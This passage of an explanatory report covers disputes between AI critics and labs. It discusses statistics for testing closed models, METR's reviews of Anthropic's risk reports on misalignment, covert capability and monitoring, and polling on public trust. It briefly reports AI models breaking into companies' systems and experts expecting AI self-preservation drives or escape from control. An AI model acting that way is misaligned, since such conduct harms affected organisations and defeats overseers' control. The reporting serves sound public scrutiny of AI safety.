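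Lack of space doesn't justify omitting a disclosure, since "I own OpenAI shares." takes twenty characters. People may omit one because it gives opponents something to attack other than the argument. But opponents often find the connection anyway, as they did with Coxon's scholarship, and it looks worse when someone else reveals it.

### Testing a claim about a closed model

Anyone can question a frontier model through a website, but only its maker can examine it directly. An outsider who wants to show that the model fails at something must first account for chance, because the model can answer the same question differently each time.

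When someone has tried a question many times, a single screenshot of a failure is almost as likely to come from a fairly good model as from a very bad one. Someone who asks a question twenty times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing at least one failure if the model fails 10% of the time, and a nearly 100% chance if it fails 90% of the time. The same problem arises when many people each try once. If a thousand users ask a question that the model gets wrong once in a thousand times, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will have a failure to post.

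The same arithmetic applies to the labs' demonstrations. If a model solves a problem in one of every ten attempts on average, a lab that runs it twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show.

Counting every attempt solves much of this. If a model fails ten times in a hundred tries, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 6% to 17%. A short run without failures is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that fails one time in seven still has about a 5% chance of completing twenty tries without one.

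The companies create other difficulties. They put hidden instructions before a user's question, and they can replace the model behind a product without changing its name. When GPT-3's nonsense about Donald Trump's tweets turned into a sensible answer, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had patched that answer or improved the model. Public tests may end up in training data, but outsiders cannot check the score a lab reports on a secret test.

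Small choices in test design also change the results. Anthropic made this point in November 2026, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Scores can shift when a question becomes multiple-choice or when the options appear in a different order. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would not help people who needed it. The company advised developers to report statistical uncertainty and document their settings so that others can repeat the test.

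A critic's counter-example should meet much the same standard. Other people need the exact prompt and any earlier messages, the model's name, the date, and whether reasoning and tools were on. They also need the number of attempts and failures, and the number of other questions the critic tried and discarded. Most screenshots on X include none of this. Marcus and Davis published nearly all of it for GPT-3 in 2020, but they kept no count of the questions they had discarded.

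Critics' claims can be proved wrong, but Cotra thinks the labs' statements about safety are often "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can judge it themselves. Without that evidence, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and a lab could choose the friendly one. She admits that METR itself fell short of this, because its investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts.

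### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has come closer than any other outside group to testing a lab's claims with access to internal information. Anthropic published two Risk Reports in 2026, each arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. METR read the internal version of the report rather than the redacted one released to the public.

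On 20 October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low as of July. They thought this was mostly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit than Anthropic did to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review is much less reassuring than the conclusion that the risk was low, because each new model is more capable than the last.

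Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked from that one document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, asking only for minor changes. A veto matters even when unused, because readers never learn about the reviews a company blocks.

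Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Then, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-level access. Six people received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic gave up its veto over what the team publishes but can still demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest of three access tiers still need approval to publish.

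An earlier agreement governed METR's largest study, in which four researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as measured by well-specified tasks, and that much of the increase came from AI itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and it includes a table of what they could and could not discuss.

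Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would show competitors how to go faster too, and so worsen the danger METR was worried about.

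His argument is sound for a training method that another lab could copy. But Mother Jones reported that OpenAI published richer data about itself less than two weeks later, so a lab can say more than Anthropic did. OpenAI may have had less to hide, because on a similar measure it found that progress had sped up only slightly.

METR published a separate review on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have published that second finding.

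The pseudonymous writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot check Anthropic at all, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside.

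METR takes no payment from the labs, though they give it access to models and free use of them. None of its staff held shares in Anthropic during the eleven-week study. One co-author declined a job offer from the company during the work, and METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw. These precautions address financial conflicts of interest better than they address a lab's power over its evaluators. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks, unlike labs, cannot remove them.

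### From deleted posts to comments in journals

METR also handled a correction unusually well. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic summarised a survey of how its staff used a new model, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR noticed the error and also objected that the sample was too small for the survey to be much evidence about the risk. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews side by side, so readers could see both the original mistake and the correction. One covered the report as METR had first received it, and the other took account of the changes Anthropic was planning. METR recommended the first review.

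Anthropic has also corrected itself in public. In July it disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. In August, while gathering files for METR, staff found a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The figures come only from Anthropic, but its account gives the cause of the error, which most corrections leave out.

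Individuals on X usually delete a mistaken post without publishing a correction. When Weil deleted his claim about the Erdős problems, he stopped it from spreading under his name, but people who had already read it learned nothing from the deletion. Newsletter writers can do better by correcting the published text. When Shin learned that a paper he had cited was satire, he put a correction at the top of his notes and left the original text below. However, subscribers who receive a newsletter by email keep the uncorrected copy unless the writer emails them again.

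Scientific journals have a formal procedure for handling criticism of a published paper. An editor sends the critical comment to the researchers who wrote the paper, asks them to respond and publishes both, with links to the paper. In January 2020 researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that an AI system had outperformed radiologists at reading mammograms. Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected that nobody could reproduce the result without the code and more details of the method. *Nature* published their comment that October, together with the Google team's reply and additional details. Anyone who finds the paper today will also find the objection, but it took nine months to appear, and in 2026 a frontier model can be out of date in that time.

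A preprint server keeps every version of a paper, so anyone can compare the Apple team's revised puzzles with the originals, or Lawsen's second formula with his first, but its moderators do not check whether a paper is right.

The largest server, arXiv, has been struggling with a flood of papers, many written with AI. Since late 2025 its computer science section has accepted position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results, and review articles only if they have passed peer review elsewhere. According to The Decoder, arXiv never officially accepted either kind, but moderators had been letting them in. In October 2026 arXiv also limited each author to two new papers a month, but submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, *Times Higher Education* reported. In May arXiv had announced a ban on authors who submit AI content, but Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors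 Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) reports doubts that staff could enforce it on such a scale.

The rule on position papers keeps out many papers with little content, but it is harder on critics than on labs. Marcus's 2018 paper on deep learning reported no new experiments, so under this rule it would probably have needed a journal's approval before it could be posted. A lab can post its opinions on its own website and expect the press to read them.

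### Arguing in the open

The best argument for settling disputes informally is speed. Bloom corrected OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems within days, whereas the radiology critics waited most of a year. Outsiders can also take part without a professorship or an editor's invitation, as when a contractor posting on LessWrong brought the funding of FrontierMath to wide attention.

Public argument sometimes gets a company to admit things that no formal procedure would have covered. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, listed nine actions by Anthropic that he thought contradicted its talk of slowing down. Amodei replied in a long post, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of them better, including a letter to Congress that explained the break-ins as "a consequence of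 the misconfiguration", which the company later walked back, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. He defended the rest and described what Anthropic had given up for safety, including holding back a new class of models from general release between February and June. He also wrote that something would be wrong if a company of that size did not attract harsh criticism "basically every day".

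Amodei did not have to reply, though, and many people never do. Informal argument also favours whoever already has an audience. The large accounts that reposted the failed refutation of the Riemann proof did not have to answer to an editor. The main venue belongs to Musk, who competes with the labs under discussion. People with careers to protect may stay out of these disputes, and Achiam's post suggests that he considered doing so.

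## What is known about the effects on attention, trust and public understanding

Most people who come across these disputes never join in, but see a post, a headline or a television interview. They may come away better informed or just less trusting of everyone involved. Researchers and pollsters have studied parts of this process, though often in party politics rather than AI. None of the studies and polls below compared people who had watched a dispute between a critic and a lab researcher to similar people who had not, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of these disputes.

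### What experts disagree about

On X, experts on AI risk can seem divided into two hostile groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey of experts' beliefs, emailed to 1,090 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety, of whom 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

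The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool and tended to say that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The clusters overlap more than one would expect from their labels. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%), while 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. The two percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two opinions are compatible, and Marcus holds views close to both.

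Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, which the survey defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), was 3.6 among safety researchers, 2.4 among academics and 2.3 among industry staff. Marcus's doubts about language models were therefore closer to the academics' typical view than his reputation as a contrarian suggests, though the survey came before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

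In the results Field reports, 21% of the experts said they knew the idea of "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little. The idea is that an AI with almost any goal will seek some of the same things, such as its own survival. Bengio's argument about machines that resist being switched off is a version of it. Field describes the 21% as the share who had heard of the idea, which leaves out those who knew it less well.

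The paper suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch a bad AI off, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with the term.

This is weak evidence that reading the literature changes minds, because people who are already worried are more likely to read it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means that knowledge of the concept accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Experts can also accept the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, sceptics who could summarise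 the other side's case well still disagreed with it.

Field also tried to persuade the experts. Each read one of four randomly assigned texts, which included an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *Wired* article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed in any group. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

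Only a tenth of those invited to the survey replied, and people interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. Field cites a much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Hubinger's estimate shocked the public in September 2026, but judging by that larger survey, many researchers would not have found it unusual.

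Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied the arguments guests made about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series, between April 2018 and March 2026. Language models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises, filling in steps the speaker had left unstated, and then labelled each premise as a claim about current facts, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement.

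The researchers paired every optimistic conclusion about extinction risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory. For those pairs, the researchers looked for the root disagreement, a clash between premises that does not result from another clash.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
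|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Speakers talked about present facts more than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

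The pattern varied with the subject. In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. In arguments about AI companions, about a third of all the disagreements were about values, such as whether comfort from a machine is as good as comfort from a friend. The set on AI companions was small, so the difference could be due to chance.

Two human reviewers found no errors in 196 of 200 extracted arguments. That is a good check on the extraction, but it is harder to decide whether two speakers really disagree about a cause or a forecast.

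The findings fit arguments about extinction better than arguments about what models can do. Marcus and Bengio differed mostly over what "deep learning" means, and the academics who argued in *Nature* differed over the meaning of AGI, but definitions hardly come up in the podcast debate on extinction. The five categories also leave out accusations about motive, which took up much of the argument over Coxon. Accusing an opponent of lobbying may be the quickest reply in a short post on X, but a podcast guest who talks to a host for hours has little reason to accuse someone who isn't there.

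### What the feed rewards

X's default feed ranks posts partly by how likely a user is to reply to, repost or like them. In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested the effect of this ranking with about 800 users, comparing the posts it chose for each person with the newest posts from the accounts that person followed. The study appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

Of the political posts the ranking chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users said the posts the ranking chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer these posts to the chronological ones. The company has since changed its ranking, so the exact figures are out of date.

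An earlier study suggests why ranking by reactions favours such posts. In 2021 Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing political side raised a post's odds of being shared by 67%.

Neither study shows that hostile posts change how readers feel after they close the app. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested for this effect during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published the results in *Science* in November 2025. For ten days, 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in their X feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar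 amount.

The experiment assigned people at random, so the change in the feed caused the change in feeling. The effect is small, but it came from ten days of use, and people use X for years. Because the experiment was about party politics, it can't show whether the effect would be smaller or larger for AI. It may be smaller, because most Americans have a party they like or dislike, while few feel any loyalty to Anthropic or to the ethics critics. It could also be larger, since people with no settled opinion may be easier to influence.

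For AI, the best measurements come from discussion communities on Reddit. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts from 25 of these communities, from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. Four of the communities discuss AI in general, and the other 21 exist to attack AI, defend it or argue about it.

The researchers called a post toxic if it was so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it was likely to make someone leave the discussion. They found that 30.0% of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in the pro-AI communities and 29.1% in the anti-AI ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

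The targets of toxic posts also differed between communities. In the general communities, two-thirds of these posts attacked AI systems and the companies that make them. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it. Some users also tried to use the site's reporting tools against the other side.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini labelled the posts. In a sample of 766 that people had also labelled, it missed about a fifth of the toxic posts, and people had judged about a quarter of the posts it flagged to be non-toxic. These errors largely offset each other, so its count of toxic posts in the sample was about 8% too high, far too little to explain a sevenfold difference.

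The discussion did not become more hostile as it drew more attention. In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator, and people flooded social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli. As more people joined the argument, the number of posts in the conflict communities rose by 141%, but the share of toxic posts stayed between 28% and 32%.

Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary Reddit users, many of whom were arguing about art, and chose most of the communities because they exist for conflict. Their 30% figure therefore does not describe public discussion of AI as a whole. It is even weaker evidence about Marcus and the staff of frontier labs, who post under their own names and have reputations to protect.

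### Tone and trust

In an online experiment published in 2019, Lars König and Regina Jucks tested how an aggressive tone affects a speaker's credibility. Participants watched a scientific debate in which one speaker, introduced as either a scientist or a lobbyist, used either neutral or aggressive language.

Viewers trusted the aggressive speaker less, found his information less credible and thought they had learned less from the debate. Labeling the speaker a lobbyist made him seem less trustworthy but did not make his information seem less credible.

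Many readers see a researcher at a frontier lab as partly a scientist and partly a lobbyist. If the result applies to these researchers, an opponent who points out that a researcher owns shares in the company will damage the researcher's standing more than the researcher's argument, and a researcher who replies with insults will damage both. But the participants did not know the speaker, whereas a reader who has followed Marcus for ten years already has an opinion of him and may enjoy a rude reply to someone on the other side.

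Even polite disagreement can lower confidence. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that showing people a conflict between experts tended to have negative effects, such as lower belief in the science. Giving people error ranges or probabilities usually did no harm. This is a problem for both sides of the AI disputes, because the experts really do disagree, and hiding that from the public to protect their credibility would be dishonest. The findings suggest that a researcher who says "I think 10%, and my colleague thinks 0.1%" may lose less trust than two researchers who call each other deluded.

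Polls about AI measure trust in companies more often than trust in scientists. Gallup (2026) reported that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen for two years before that decline, a period that included the extinction statement, the dispute over OpenAI's contracts and the fight over the California bill. The rise suggests that public disputes about AI were not steadily eroding trust in the industry, unless something else, such as people's own experience of the products, was increasing it at the same time.

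*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September, found that 24% of Americans had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none. Quinnipiac's question differed from Gallup's, so the gap between Gallup's 27% and Quinnipiac's 24% cannot show that trust fell after Coxon's warning.

### Extinction and present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the ethics critics' complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, which *PNAS* published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, described immediate harms such as bias, or praised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them.

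The extinction headlines made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about the immediate harms in any case.

Polls from autumn 2026 also suggest that people can worry about both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents causing harm on their own, even though they were asked three weeks after Coxon's thread, when the news was full of stories about the danger from AI agents. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

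Gebru, Bender and their co-authors were also worried about lawmakers' limited time. A person can fear two things at once, but a Senate committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend that morning on facial recognition. Hoes and Gilardi answered the claim about the public with their experiments, but the claim about institutions remains open. Testing it would mean counting hearings, bills, grants and news stories on each subject before and after the famous warnings.

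### Before and after September 2026

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest useful record of American opinion on AI. It has repeatedly asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
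| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July to August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement all came in those months, but millions of people also began using ChatGPT then, and the poll cannot separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product. The figure hardly moved over the next three years, although newsletters gave heavy coverage to the disputes over the Apple paper, GPT-5 and many smaller matters. The question may miss some changes, because someone who goes from mildly uneasy to terrified gives the same answer both times.

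Johnston passed on Blue Rose Research's claim about the surge in attention to AI after Coxon's thread of 8 September, but he gave no figures. The firm's earlier work measured which issues people consider most important. For *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (March 2026), it asked people, "Which of these issues do you believe is the most important facing America today?" It used a method called maxdiff, in which people choose between a few issues at a time and a statistical model combines their choices into a ranking.

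In March AI ranked 30th of 40 issues, though it was rising faster than any other. An issue that starts so low can have a record week and still matter less to most voters than the cost of food. The method also measures only relative importance, so AI can rise in the ranking because people care less about something else.

Blue Rose Research, the pollster, describes its staff as passionate and progressive, and its clients include progressive organisations. ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, attacked another of the firm's reports on AI in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). It pointed out that the report's last slide identified the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". That is a good reason to distrust the firm's questions about slogans, but it matters less for a ranking that uses the same question each time, because a constant slant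 would affect the level more than the change over time.

In a survey of 1,277 adults by Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos, which ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The pollsters did not test what people had learned from that news, so the figure is evidence of attention but not of understanding.

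Opinions about AI itself moved much less. In the same survey, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly four points. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question would not detect a change in fears about extinction, since a person can expect AI to be useful at work this year and also expect it to be deadly in ten years.

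The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine *The Argument*, which ended on 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). In a poll of 2,064 adults for *Politico*, held from 13 to 15 September, 63% chose an answer that put the risk at moderate or higher (The Blaze, *Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). In a Quinnipiac poll later that month, 73% said they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

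These figures do not show a rise from 27% to 73% over the summer, because the polls asked different questions. Hubinger, who puts the odds above 10%, could consistently say that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is significant and that he is very concerned, so he would count differently in each poll. *Politico*'s survey was also run only once, five days after the thread, so there is no earlier result to compare it with.

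People who think AI is likely to cause extinction may not act on that belief. In the June poll that Jain describes, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. About 2% did so and also thought extinction likely, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than among everyone else. People may doubt that their vote can affect the danger, or they may tick "likely" without much thought.

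In October, after the thread and the argument that followed, AI was still not among voters' top issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, and that it ranked eleventh of 16 issues. The 44% cannot be compared with the 6% in June, because Pew let people call every issue very important.

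Even a larger change in opinion would not show what effect Coxon or his critics had. Coxon's thread, Hubinger's reply, Amodei's proposal to slow down and Trump's "hoax" post all came within weeks of each other, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. Polls taken before and after September measure only the combined effect of these events.

An experiment could isolate the effect of the quarrels by showing one randomly assigned group a real exchange between a critic and a lab researcher, showing another group the same claims and evidence without the quarrel, and then testing what each group knew and whom it trusted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group (16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.03²). The study would be large, but smaller than Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined. A follow-up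 a few weeks later could test whether participants remembered the facts or only the insults.

The clearest change over the years is a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. The figure later rose to 61% among liberals but stayed almost the same among conservatives, at 44%. The rise began before Coxon, as YouGov had already found more Americans worried about AI ending the human race later in 2025 than in March of that year.

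Koçak and colleagues fear that disagreements now based on forecasts will become conflicts of identity, which evidence is less likely to settle. In *Politico*'s poll, 58% of people who had voted for the Democrat in 2024 wanted a pause in AI development, compared with 44% of Trump voters. This gap is consistent with that fear, though it could also reflect how voters feel about the president, who opposes a slowdown. The gap does not extend to every question, as 17% of each group thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Republican voters also told Pew Research Center, by 44% to 14%, that they dislike politicians who support building data centres nearby.
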